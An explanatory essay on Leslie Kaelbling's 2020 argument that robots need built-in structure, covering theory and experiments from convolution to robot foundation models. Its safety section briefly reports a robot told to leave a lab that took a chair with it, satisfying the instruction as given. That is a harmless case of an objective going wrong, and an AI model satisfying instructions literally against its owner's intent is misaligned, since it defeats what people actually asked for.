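# Leslie Kaelbling's 2020 essay "The foundation of efficient robot learning"

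## What the essay says and the problem it addresses

*The foundation of efficient robot learning* is an essay by the roboticist Leslie Pack Kaelbling on how robots should learn, published in *Science* in August 2020 (volume 369, pages 915–916). Kaelbling is a professor of computer science and engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. She has doubts about reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, though she was an early contributor to the method and wrote her doctoral thesis on it.

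In the ten years before the essay, machine learning had transformed computer vision and language processing but not intelligent robotics, which aims to build robots that can do many kinds of tasks in many kinds of places. Kaelbling attributes the difference largely to data. A program that labels photographs can learn from ones people have already taken, but a robot has to pull on drawers to learn what happens when one is stuck. Such experience is hard to collect, and a general-purpose robot needs a lot of it because the situations it must handle vary so much.

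### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Most of the successes Kaelbling has in mind came from supervised learning. The learner receives inputs paired with the correct outputs, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and adjusts itself until it also gives good outputs for new inputs.

Reinforcement learning (RL) suits a robot better, because a robot acts in sequences and nobody can supply the correct action for every moment. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the basic loop. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. In the survey's example, an agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. When it later takes the same action in state 65, it receives only 5 units and lands in state 44. Nobody tells the agent which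 of its four possible actions would have been best in the long run. It has to work that out from rewards that vary from one try to the next and may arrive long after the action that earned them.

The agent is looking for a policy, which in the survey's simplest case maps each state to an action. A real robot never observes the whole state of the world, so Kaelbling used a wider definition in *Doing for robots what nature did for us* (2020), a talk she gave at MIT six months before the essay. There, a policy is the program that maps everything the robot has sensed and done so far to its next action. Every robot has a policy in this sense, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it. Roboticists disagree about how to find a good one.

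The robot's actions also determine what data it gets. A robot that cannot open the fridge will collect no data about what is inside. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a room full of gambling machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull gives information about one machine only, so an agent that settles early on a fairly good machine may never discover a better one. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label does not change which photograph comes next. In their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues also note that agents which start with no knowledge have trouble finding the interesting parts of their world, because they wander at random and never get near the goal.

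"Deep" RL uses many-layered neural networks. By 2020 it had produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Kaelbling takes these results seriously, but her essay argues against the conclusion, which she calls tempting, that RL could replace the traditional engineering of robots altogether.

### A robot in an older person's home

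Kaelbling's example is a robot that helps in an older person's home. It would need considerable knowledge and skill when it arrived, but it would also have to learn on the job, because no manufacturer can know where the person keeps the tea or which door sticks. Kaelbling says this learning must be sample-efficient, generalizable, compositional and incremental.

Sample-efficient learning needs few examples. The owner may show the robot how to work the sticking door two or three times, but nobody will do so ten thousand times. Trials on real machines are slow even in a laboratory. Kaelbling said in the February talk that when her group taught a robot to pour and scoop chickpeas, students had to run around picking them up.

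Learning is generalizable if it applies in situations other than the ones the robot learned in. A robot that has learned to set the table with the everyday dishes should also manage when a visitor brings different plates. In a later chapter, *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025) allow a robot to start with just the blue dishes of one house and broaden its skill with experience.

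Kaelbling calls learning compositional if the robot stores what it learns in a form that it can combine with what it already knows. A robot that can pick things up should not have to relearn that skill for a teapot when it learns to pour tea; in the talk, she called the idea of relearning it "ridiculous". Her group's robot had learned about pouring and pushing. When a bowl was out of convenient reach, the robot slid it closer with one hand so that it could pour with the other. The robot's planner put this sequence together from the separate skills, without anyone having programmed it.

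The last requirement, incremental learning, means the robot can keep adding knowledge and abilities over time. If the owner's routine changes, the robot should learn the new one and still be able to do the laundry. This is difficult for some learned systems because, as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez point out, a model trained as one piece can lose old knowledge when it learns something new.

In Kaelbling's judgement, most deep RL methods of 2020 fell short on all four counts. They could acquire surprising abilities, but they generally needed a lot of experience and did not generalize well. She calls them neither compositional nor incremental because they were monolithic, both in training and in use. If a single network holds everything the robot can do, there is no separate "pouring" part to join to "opening a cupboard", and no obvious place to add a skill without disturbing the rest. The essay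 is only two pages long, which left her little room to document this claim.

### In the factory and in the wild

Kaelbling divides a robot's life into time "in the factory," when engineers design and train it before delivery, and time "in the wild," when it works for its owner. The factory is where the robot is made, though she mentioned in the talk that an earlier audience had thought she meant robots that work in factories.

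The division gives her a way to state the engineer's problem exactly. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez write it as a search, carried out in the factory, for the policy π that maximizes

$$\sum_{w} V(\pi, w)\,P(w).$$

Here w is one possible world the robot might meet, such as a particular house, with its layout, the job to be done there and the physical laws that govern it. P(w) is the probability of meeting that world, and V(π, w) is the value of what happens when the robot follows the policy π in it. A welding robot on an assembly line faces nearly the same world every day, so its engineers can write a very specific program. For a robot that might go to any house, the sum covers an enormous variety of worlds, and a policy that does well across them will probably have to include some ability to learn after delivery. In the talk, Kaelbling applied this to the old debate over how much to build into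 a robot. Once somebody has specified the worlds and the values, there is a best program, which contains whatever it needs to, and the hard part is finding it.

Mistakes matter more in the wild than in the factory. In the wild, every collision with a wall counts, so Kaelbling would judge a learner by its total reward from the first moment, including its early mistakes. Regret, as defined in the 1996 survey, is how far that total falls short of what perfect behaviour from the start would have earned. In the factory, engineers who have a good simulator can let a simulated robot fail as often as they like, using only computing time. She compares RL in that setting to a compiler, a program that translates code from one form into another, because it turns a simulator into a policy. She thought most RL research of the day belonged in the factory, although researchers still counted interactions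 with the world as if they had to be kept to a minimum.

The essay's demand for sample efficiency applies most strongly after a robot is delivered. A deep RL system that masters a task through vast practice in simulation is therefore a counterexample only if it can then learn something new in an unfamiliar house from a few tries.

### The order of the argument

Kaelbling begins with the gap between progress in machine learning and progress in robotics, which she attributes to the difficulty of collecting data that come only from acting. She accepts RL as the right way to frame a robot's learning problem, but uses the example of a household robot to argue that RL as practised in 2020 could not solve it alone. She argues that robots also need inductive bias, meaning knowledge or structure built into a learner so that it prefers some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well.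 She then takes up an objection from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, who holds that building in human knowledge has a poor record. In response, she asks which biases give a learner enough help without badly hampering it when they are wrong or too narrow. She expects robotics to need two sources of such biases. One is meta-learning, in which engineers use machine learning in the factory to find a learner that will learn quickly in the wild. The other is human insight, drawn from engineering and the study of natural intelligence. Her example of successful human insight is convolution, a structure that engineers build into vision networks.

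### Where the view came from

Kaelbling had held something like this position for 25 years. Her first job, at the research institute SRI, was to make a robot travel down a corridor using sonar. By her account in the February talk, she knew nothing about robots, and she spent weeks changing her program each time the robot crashed. The robot eventually got down the corridor, but she noticed that she, rather than the robot, had learned to navigate by sonar. She decided that next time the robot should do the learning, and she reinvented a version of RL (with "pleasure" in place of reward) before she found the existing literature.

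By 1995 she was trying to apply RL to large problems and had lost confidence in pure learning. She showed the MIT audience a slide from that year in which she rejected as a "romantic ideal" the hope for "a big pile of circuitry that learns to be an intelligent agent". Designers would instead have to supply "lots of structure and many small circumscribed learning problems". She told the audience that she still believed this. She reached the same conclusion a year later in a survey written with Littman and Moore. In every working RL system they examined, including a juggling robot and a robot that pushed boxes, the builders had needed to add pre-programmed knowledge to the basic algorithm. To solve highly complex problems, they wrote, researchers would have to give up learning from a blank slate.

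Kaelbling reached her conclusion before deep learning existed in its modern form, so the essay was not a hasty reaction to it. But a sceptic could fairly ask whether the results of the 2010s should have changed her conclusion more.

Kaelbling's test for a general-purpose robot is making tea in any kitchen. People almost everywhere put leaves of some sort in hot water, she told the MIT audience, and a person in a stranger's house could find what they needed and make tea. A robot that started out able only to learn by trial and error would ruin the kitchen before it learned the task. Programming the whole job by hand won't work either, because engineers aren't clever enough to write down how to do things such as recognize a face. Five years later, Woods (2025), in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, called the tea task "almost impossible" for the robots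 of the day.

### Two easy misreadings

In the essay, Kaelbling calls for "multiple levels of machine learning": in the factory, in the wild, and in the search for learners that will do well in the wild. In the talk, she showed films of a robot with "not a shred" of machine learning in it clearing obstacles out of its way and lifting bottles to find out which was full. She and her colleague Tomás Lozano-Pérez had written most of the code. She was pleased with its overall design but called the approach unsustainable because it required endlessly adjusting models by hand. She wanted to keep the design and have the robot learn the models.

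Kaelbling's 2020 essay criticizes RL as a complete replacement for engineering. It would also be a mistake to read it as a verdict on robot foundation models, the large networks that developers pretrain on varied data, often including images and text, and then use to control robots on many tasks. A model that learns mainly from recorded human demonstrations avoids part of the problem she described, because it does not have to discover everything through trial and error. In later work, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez distinguish RL in simulation from supervised learning on large collections of demonstrations, and they use pretrained vision and language models for several jobs in their own robot design. They also doubt that either kind of training will produce a truly general robot without added structure. That claim is broader than the one in *Science* and needs separate evidence.

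### Safety and the choice of goals

Kaelbling mentions safety only once, at the end of the essay, together with the problem of specifying a robot's rewards. None of her four requirements concerns safety, and a robot could meet all four while efficiently learning to do something its owner does not want.

In *Leslie Kaelbling*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from before the essay, Kaelbling said that people can think value alignment is important without fearing a "robot apocalypse". Value alignment is the problem of making a machine's objectives match those of the people it serves. She expected engineers to spend less time designing algorithms and more time designing objectives. In a talk at MIT, she showed a film of a harmless case in which an objective went wrong. The researchers told a robot to leave the laboratory and expected it to move a chair out of the way, but it took the chair with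 it, which satisfied the instruction as given. When a listener at the talk asked about worst cases, she agreed that good average performance is not enough, since excellent work in one house does not make up for burning down another.

Kaelbling went further five months later in *The engineering science of embodied intelligence* (2021), a post for her laboratory's blog. She called value alignment a concern "of critical importance" that should pervade design choices, and asked how anyone could specify all the trade-offs a robot would face in even one day in a household, or how averse to risk it should be. She offered no solution, but she did describe how a robot should behave when it is uncertain. It should act more cautiously, fall back on simple safe strategies when it gets into trouble, and ask a person for help or enter a "safe mode" if every other action looks worse. Such behaviour matters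 more when robots keep learning after deployment, because a robot that has spent a year adapting to one household no longer behaves quite as it did when its makers tested it.

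## Theory: why built-in structure should reduce the data a robot needs

Kaelbling's case for built-in structure starts from the fact that, for any learner, a finite set of examples never determines what to do in a situation outside the set. Suppose a learner has to work out the rule for when a car brakes from ten yes/no facts, each telling whether another car occupies a particular zone of the road. The ten facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. After the learner has seen the right answer for 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and each could go either way. So 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, agree with everything the learner has seen. In any one of the 24 remaining situations, the car brakes under exactly half of these rules.

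The learner therefore has to prefer some rules to others before it sees any data, and that preference is its inductive bias. The essay's example is the assumption that a car's braking depends only on nearby cars. If three of the ten zones are near, only eight combinations matter, and eight well-chosen examples are enough to learn the whole rule. In her undated slides *Bridging intelligent robotics and cognitive science*, Kaelbling gives the rule of thumb that the data a learner needs usually grow exponentially with some measure of how complex its possible rules are. In the braking example, the measure is the number of zones the rule may depend on.

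The assumption has to be true, or nearly so. If cars also brake for a pile-up far ahead, a learner that ignores the seven distant zones will get those cases wrong however many examples it sees. A weaker bias would let the learner start with rules about nearby cars and abandon them if the evidence contradicted them, but it would then need more examples.

### What convolution saves

The essay uses convolution as its example of a good bias. One layer of a vision network might turn a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels into another image of the same size, such as a map of edges. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so if every input pixel connects to every output pixel, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights to learn. A convolutional layer computes each output pixel from the 3 × 3 block of input pixels around the same spot and uses the same filter everywhere, so it has only nine weights to learn.

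This saving comes from two assumptions. Spatial locality means that each output pixel depends only on nearby input pixels, which cuts the layer to nine weights per output pixel, or 9,216 in all. Translation invariance means that a pattern has the same significance wherever it appears, so all 1,024 positions can share one set of nine weights.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved that networks with fewer weights need fewer examples for a simplified vision problem, though this is not guaranteed in general. Each image consists of k patches of d numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a faint pattern or its negative, the other patches contain noise, and the network has to tell which version is present. A convolutional network needs on the order of k + d examples. A network with locality but no shared weights needs at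 least on the order of kd, and a fully connected network at least k²d. For 100 patches of 10 numbers, ignoring constant factors, these are 110, 1,000 and 100,000 examples. The fully connected network needs the most because it has to learn where the patches are and then learn the pattern separately in each one. The proof applies to gradient descent and similar training methods. A fully connected network can compute the same functions as a convolutional one, so a different training method might eliminate the difference.

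Tasks that break these assumptions are easy to find. A machine may have two identical buttons, one to start it and one to stop it. A convolutional layer gives the same output for both because their surroundings look the same, and more data will not help. The locality assumption fails when the task is to check whether the left and right edges of an image match. Stacking layers can connect the two edges, but with a 3 × 3 filter information moves only one pixel per layer, so crossing an image 32 pixels wide takes 31 layers.

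Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, found the same trade-off in theory. Local filters help a network generalize but limit what it can express. They also found that some ways of reusing weights give similar guarantees even though they ignore the task's symmetry. These guarantees limit how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images, but a network built on the wrong assumption can still do badly on both.

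### Recombining parts

A convolutional network reuses one filter across an image. Compositional structure similarly lets a robot reuse pieces of knowledge across tasks. If a robot learns 10 actions, 10 objects and 10 places, it can combine these 30 parts into 1,000 tasks, such as wiping the tray in the pantry. Learning an eleventh object would add 100 more tasks.

This count is right only if the parts are close to independent. If every object needs its own version of every action, because lifting an egg is so different from lifting a pan, the robot has to learn 100 pairs, plus the 10 places. If the place matters too, perhaps because a low shelf blocks the arm, the number goes back up to 1,000.

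Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez expect such trouble partly because a good grasp depends on the shapes of both the object and the gripper, on friction and on how the weight is distributed, and because putting a box of sugar away may mean rearranging the shelf first. They propose leaving these interactions to a planner. A robot can learn one test for whether its arm will hit the table and another for whether a sandwich will slide off a plate, then search for a movement that passes both, without separate training on tables with sandwiches. The tests still have to cover everything that matters, and the search takes time.

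### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning automates part of the search for good biases. An inner optimization learns a single task from a little data, and an outer optimization adjusts the inner learner until it does well across many tasks.

The best-known version is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed to find good starting weights for a network. If θ stands for those weights, Lᵢ for the loss (the error) on task i, and α for the size of a learning step, MAML looks for

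$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big).$$

The expression in the large brackets gives the weights after one step of gradient descent, which moves θ in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. MAML therefore evaluates a starting point by the loss after that step. In practice, the inner step uses a few examples from a task, and the outer optimization measures the loss on new examples from the same task.

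An example with a single weight θ shows why the starting point matters. Let the loss be (θ − c)², where c is the best weight for the task, and let the step size be 0.25. One gradient step then moves θ halfway to c and cuts the loss to a quarter. With two training tasks, c = 0 and c = 4, the best starting point is θ = 2. On a new task with c = 3, one step from there cuts the loss from 1 to 0.25, while one step from θ = 10 cuts it from 49 to 12.25. Both learners reduce their loss by the same factor, so the first ends with a lower loss only because it starts closer to c.

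Plain averaging, which uses the single weight that does best on both tasks without adaptation, also starts at 2 here because the two tasks are symmetric. The methods give different starts if one task is easier to adjust to than the other. For example, if the loss on the second task is 2(θ − 4)², one step reaches that task's best weight from anywhere. MAML then starts at θ = 0, which is already the best weight for the first task, and has no loss on either task after one step. Averaging starts at about 2.67 and still has a loss of about 1.78 on the first task after the step.

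The new task also has to resemble the old ones. If c were 100, starting at 2 would be worse than starting at the arbitrary 10. A household robot's practice tasks at the factory therefore have to cover the kinds of tasks its owner will ask for.

Kaelbling also objects that meta-learning moves the need for experience into the factory without removing it. In the RL version of MAML, a robot makes several attempts at each task, adapts, and then makes more attempts to test how well it adapted. With 20 tasks, and 20 attempts at each before and after adapting, one outer update takes 800 attempts, which are easy to collect only in a simulator.

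### More ideas like convolution

Kaelbling proposes finding more ideas like convolution, which would reduce the work of learning both in the factory and in the wild. In her February 2020 talk, she said engineers were comfortable with convolution because it makes sense as signal processing and brains seem to have something similar. Engineers build in the structure and let the network learn the filter weights. She wanted to know "what 10 other things" they could treat the same way, and she suggests three in the essay.

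One example of built-in structure is forward search with a mental model, in which a robot predicts the results of several possible actions before taking one. Engineers supply the search procedure, and the robot learns what its actions do.

Another kind of built-in structure is knowledge that isn't tied to particular objects. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give the rule that if A contains B, and B is light, then moving A also moves B. A kitchen with 50 objects has 2,450 ordered pairs, and the robot can learn the rule once for all of them. Researchers call such a rule "lifted" because it refers to objects by their properties rather than their identities. A lifted rule can fail if it leaves out a relevant property. This one doesn't account for holes in A, so it fails for water in a colander.

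The last candidate for built-in structure is reasoning in three-dimensional space. When a robot crosses a kitchen, nearly every pixel in its camera image changes, but the kettle does not move. If the robot stores the kettle's position in the room, it does not have to relearn that position from each new view.

Research on physical simulation gives some idea of how much built-in geometry helps. An equivariant network guarantees that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on many randomly rotated copies of the same examples. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on predicting how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant networks needed less data, though augmentation closed that gap if training went on long enough. The equivariant networks also performed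 better at every amount of computation tested.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with computing power when networks learned the forces between atoms. This runs against the common belief that large models can learn such symmetries from data. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) reported that, in tests on small molecules, models with built-in symmetry improved faster as data increased. But data augmentation sometimes worked better when data were scarce, so the advantage may not appear where a roboticist would most want it.

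Molecules are also a favourable case because the laws that govern them are the same in every direction. In a kitchen, gravity pulls in one direction, so a robot that treated upright and upside-down cups of tea alike would spill the tea. An engineer could still safely build in symmetry under rotation about a vertical axis, but this is a weaker assumption and saves less data.

### Designing a robot or evolving one

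Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez developed these ideas into a fuller theory in their 2025 chapter. They start from the sum over possible worlds, Σ V(π, w)P(w), and consider ways to find a policy π that maximizes it, ranging from pure design to pure evolution.

At the design end, engineers write as much of the program as they can from what they know about the robot's possible worlds. This has worked for space missions and nuclear reactors, where the signals are fairly simple and the programmers understand the situations in detail. Neither condition holds for a household robot. At the evolution end, engineers build a simulator that covers the possible worlds and let a general-purpose learner find the whole policy. If the robot must keep learning after delivery, the factory process must also produce its learning method.

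The sum doesn't favour either end. With a perfect simulator and unlimited computing, evolution could in principle find the best policy. The authors argue against this approach on practical grounds, weighing four things: the engineers' work, the computation in the factory, the robot's performance after delivery (including how much training it needs for new abilities), and the computation it needs to choose each action. They conclude that engineers should choose the modules and the ways of combining them, and leave most of the contents to machine learning.

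### Why a world model can be simpler than a policy

The theory depends on having the robot learn a model of how actions change the world and use it to plan. A policy gives the next action directly, but a world model can be much simpler to learn. In her talk, Kaelbling gave the example of Go, where a policy for playing well is very hard to write down, but the rules determine the best first move and a powerful enough computer could calculate it from them.

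Suppose a building has 100 rooms, each with doors to at most four others. A world model needs at most 400 facts about which door leads where. A policy that can take the robot from any room to any other needs 9,900 entries, one for each combination of start and goal. If somebody locks a door, two facts in the model change, but many of the policy's entries may have to change. The robot can also use the same model for any goal, and it can learn the model from every action it takes, even those that earn no reward.

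For some tasks, the policy is simpler than the model. A thermostat's policy is to turn on the heating when the room is cold, which is much simpler than a model of how heat moves through the house. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez say only that the model is simpler for "many problems". They acknowledge that learned policies have clearly beaten more heavily engineered methods at walking and at skilful handling of objects, where a robot also has to react too fast for much planning.

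A model still needs the right form to save data. Suppose 20 yes/no facts describe a house. They can combine in more than a million ways, and a complete table of what one action does would need a row for each. If each fact's new value depends on only three of the old values, 20 tables with eight rows each are enough, or 160 rows in all. In the chapter's example, the only things in the house that affect the indoor temperature are the heater and whether a window is open. Splitting the state into separate facts saves data when each action changes few facts and each fact depends on few others. According to the chapter, the split may not save data by itself.

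### When modules need exponentially less data

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez also assert that training several small modules "can require exponentially less data" than training one large one. They offer no proof, but Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues derived a similar result in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024). In their model, the number of examples that a single undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the number that a modular network needs does not depend on the input dimensions.

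The theory applies only when the task is a sum of separate parts, each of which depends on only a few dimensions, and the network has the same form. The derivation also treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is a common simplification. When the researchers trained real networks to predict sums of sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than an undivided one because gradient descent had trouble finding the right modules. The modular network did better only after they added a procedure that looked for the modules first. Even then, the amount of data needed rose with the number of dimensions.

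Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, measured how much data networks need to find the modules in a task. They gave networks a task made of D unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. The networks mixed all the inputs together under ordinary training. A penalty on strong activity in heavily connected units made them separate the functions, but only with enough data, and the amount needed grew exponentially with D.

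They argue that a learner has to see examples that are close together in every dimension before it can tell that one input has no effect on another's output, and such examples become very rare as dimensions are added. If one function alone takes m examples, a fully flexible learner needs on the order of D·mᴰ examples to learn D functions, while a learner that already knows the structure needs on the order of m. For four functions and m = 10, that is 40,000 examples compared with 10.

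The exponential saving therefore comes from knowing how the task divides, and a modular network that has to discover the division may save little. This fits Kaelbling's view that engineers should supply the structure. It also makes their choice of modules critical, and in a real setting such as a kitchen they have to work out what the modules should be. When her group taught a robot to pour, a person decided which variables mattered. Engineers can also supply only part of the structure. For the house with 20 facts, they can assume that the new value of each fact depends on only three of the 20 old values, without saying which three. The learner then has 1,140 possible sets to compare for each fact, but it needs far less data than if each new value could depend on all 20 old ones.

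### The cost of planning

A robot that plans needs less data but more computation each time it acts. According to Kaelbling's slides, search time usually grows either exponentially with the length of the solution or in proportion to the number of possible states. With 10 actions available at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans, too many to check one by one.

If the robot can divide those 20 steps into five stages of four steps and plan each stage separately, it has only 5 × 10⁴ = 50,000 short sequences to consider, plus the work of choosing the stages. But the stages, like the modules, must be nearly independent. For example, if the robot puts the shopping down in front of the pantry door, it makes the next stage harder.

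Uncertainty adds to the computation planning requires, and Kaelbling told her audience that exact planning under uncertainty is hopeless in general. Her group's robots planned for the most likely outcome, looked at what happened and planned again. She described this as "bad models, not very good planners, but really good feedback control". It works when mistakes are easy to undo. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez warn that a robot planning this way does not consider how bad an unlikely outcome might be, and considering every branch takes much more computation. They propose training fast policies on the planner's past solutions, then using those policies in familiar situations and the slower planner when something looks new.

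Their chapter also cites a theoretical result from Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021). *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* studies models that produce a sequence one symbol at a time, with a limited amount of computation for each symbol. Under a standard assumption about hard search problems, it proves that no such model of reasonable size can represent certain sets of sequences, however much data it is trained on, even though it is easy to check whether a sequence belongs to the set. The chapter presents this as evidence that models which compute more at run time can learn richer functions from the same amount of data. But the theorem is about what a compact model can represent, and it doesn't estimate how many examples a planning robot would save.

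## Experiments: what large-scale training and built-in structure have each achieved

In October 2020, two months after Kaelbling's essay appeared, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tested whether image recognition needs convolution, her example of a good built-in bias. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, they applied the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to photographs with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into patches, for example 16 × 16 pixels each, and treats them like the words of a sentence. Convolution starts by combining neighbouring pixels, but a transformer can combine any patch with any other from the first layer. At the start of training, it has no information about which patches are neighbours.

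Whether a transformer or a convolutional network did better depended on the amount of training data. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed about as much computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The usual test was ImageNet, in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One large transformer scored 77% after training on 1.3 million images, 85% after 14 million and 87% after 303 million. The best transformer scored 88.55%, while a leading convolutional network trained on the same 303 million images scored 87.54%. The transformer took about a quarter as much computation to train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

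The transformer also learned some of the structure that its designers had left out. After training, its internal codes for the positions of nearby patches were similar, and some parts of its early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as convolution does. Building in the two-dimensional grid made little difference. In a quick version of the test, the network scored 64.0% with separate codes for rows and columns, 64.2% with the patches simply numbered in order, and 61.4% with no position information.

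Convolution still helped when computing was limited. A small transformer with convolutional layers in front scored 84.9%, slightly more than a plain transformer that used twice as much computing. The largest such hybrid tied with a plain transformer at 87.1%, using about the same amount of computing.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) questioned whether transformers had an advantage even with plenty of data. They trained purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, and their best one reached 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of training on Google's chips. They estimated that transformers that scored 90.2% and 90.3% would have needed 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours. The comparison is approximate because the transformer scores came from other papers, which used a slightly different collection of images. Smith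 and colleagues concluded that data and computing matter most for any sensibly designed network. Kaelbling had asked for biases that help without badly hampering the learner, and at this scale convolution gave no clear advantage but did no harm.

Developers now use both transformers and convolutional networks. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and smaller networks of both kinds, trained to imitate it and suited to different amounts of computing power. In *nnFoundation* (2026), Harsy, Wald and colleagues pretrained one network of each kind on 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional network did best at outlining body parts and diseased tissue. Across 34 collections of scans, it beat a strong system trained from scratch for each collection by 1.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap, which no other pretrained model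 in the comparison managed. The transformer ranked first at judgements about a whole scan, such as classifying it, although its lead in classification was within the margin of error.

Harsy and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining does not remove the trade-off between the designs. Two million scans is a small dataset compared with 4 billion photographs, so the trade-off might still shrink with more data. But researchers in robotics, like those in medicine, cannot download billions of examples.

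### Half a million hours of practice

In 2025 the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that robotics was 100,000 years short of the data it would need to repeat the success of language models. That is roughly how long a person would take to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time.

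By this measure, robotics has barely started. When the robotics company Generalist announced its first large model in November 2025, it had recorded 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take nearly 1,700 years.

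Goldberg's estimate rests on two weak assumptions. It treats an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects as equal amounts of data, but an hour of video and hand movements contains far more raw information than the 14,400 words read in that time, although much of that information is repetitive. It also assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model, but a robot model can start from a network already trained on text and images, and it may become useful long before it has 100,000 years of practice.

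Generalist's results support the second objection. The company pretrains a network on its recordings and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks. It found that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law,

$$L(D) = (D_c/D)^{\alpha}.$$

Here L is the error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. More pretraining improved predictions on all 16 sets of tasks that Generalist tried and raised success rates on real robots. Networks with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the recordings mattered more than their volume.

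By April 2026 the company had more than 500,000 hours of recordings, or about 57 years. They came from people wearing inexpensive sensors, with no robot data at all. Generalist's *GEN-1* gives these success rates for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

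GEN-1 was trained on about an hour of robot data for each of these tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%. The first two columns compare versions of GEN-0 with and without pretraining, so they are good evidence that the recordings help. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to explain because the company changed several things at once. It added data and computing, used RL to let the robots learn from their own attempts, and changed how the model runs.

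GEN-1 also serviced vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would have only about a 13% chance of doing this, so either GEN-1's true success rate is higher or the company filmed a good run.

### Robots that plan

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's evidence is different and comes from robots that use explicit models of their actions to search for a plan. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot had to put a green block on a "stove" at one end of a table, turn the stove on and then serve the block in the middle. Neither arm could reach the whole table, so the planner had the left arm leave the green block near the middle for the right arm to collect. A purple block in the way was too wide to grasp, so the robot pushed it aside first.

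Another robot opened a bottle with a child-proof cap, which has to be pressed down while it turns. Its model described the forces needed and the ways to produce them. In the run shown, the robot pressed and turned the cap with a tool, put the tool away and lifted the cap off. The model also allowed it to steady the bottle in a vice or on a high-friction mat.

A third robot had no models of the objects in advance. Its job was to put everything on a blue mat, but at first it could see only a large box. After moving the box onto the mat, it found two smaller objects that the box had hidden. It could not reach over the box to place them, so it took the box off the mat, put the small objects down and then put the box back.

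The chapter presents each of these as a single illustrated run. These runs show that planning can solve problems with many interacting constraints, but not how often it succeeds or whether a learned policy would do better. Engineers had also supplied much of the robots' knowledge. A fair comparison would have to count both that work and Generalist's half a million hours of recordings.

The chapter's learning experiments bear more directly on the essay's claim about data. In the PDSketch system, a person specifies the basic structure of each action's rules, and neural networks learn to recognize the relevant conditions and predict the effects. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez report that even a very small amount of this structure substantially reduced the data needed for learning. Another system started with a few basic skills and labelled demonstrations. It learned when each skill would work and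 what it would change, then used this knowledge to plan for problems substantially more complex than those in its training.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report numerical results for a similar idea in *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*. Suppose a robot sees somebody pick up a mug 40 cm from the robot's base. If it records the movement as "reach to 40 cm", it will miss a mug at 60 cm. Recording the hand's position relative to the mug makes the same movement work in both places. This assumes that only the relative position matters, which would be wrong if a shelf blocked the new position.

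Their system, APPL, uses a language model to propose several such assumptions for each skill and writes a separate policy for each assumption. A second language-model agent then reads descriptions of the policies and chooses among them. On six simulated tasks, with two demonstrations each, APPL succeeded in 89.6% of tests outside the demonstrated conditions, compared with 37.9% for a method that used one fixed assumption about relative positions. Both methods had built-in structure, so the gap shows the value of choosing the right structure for each skill.

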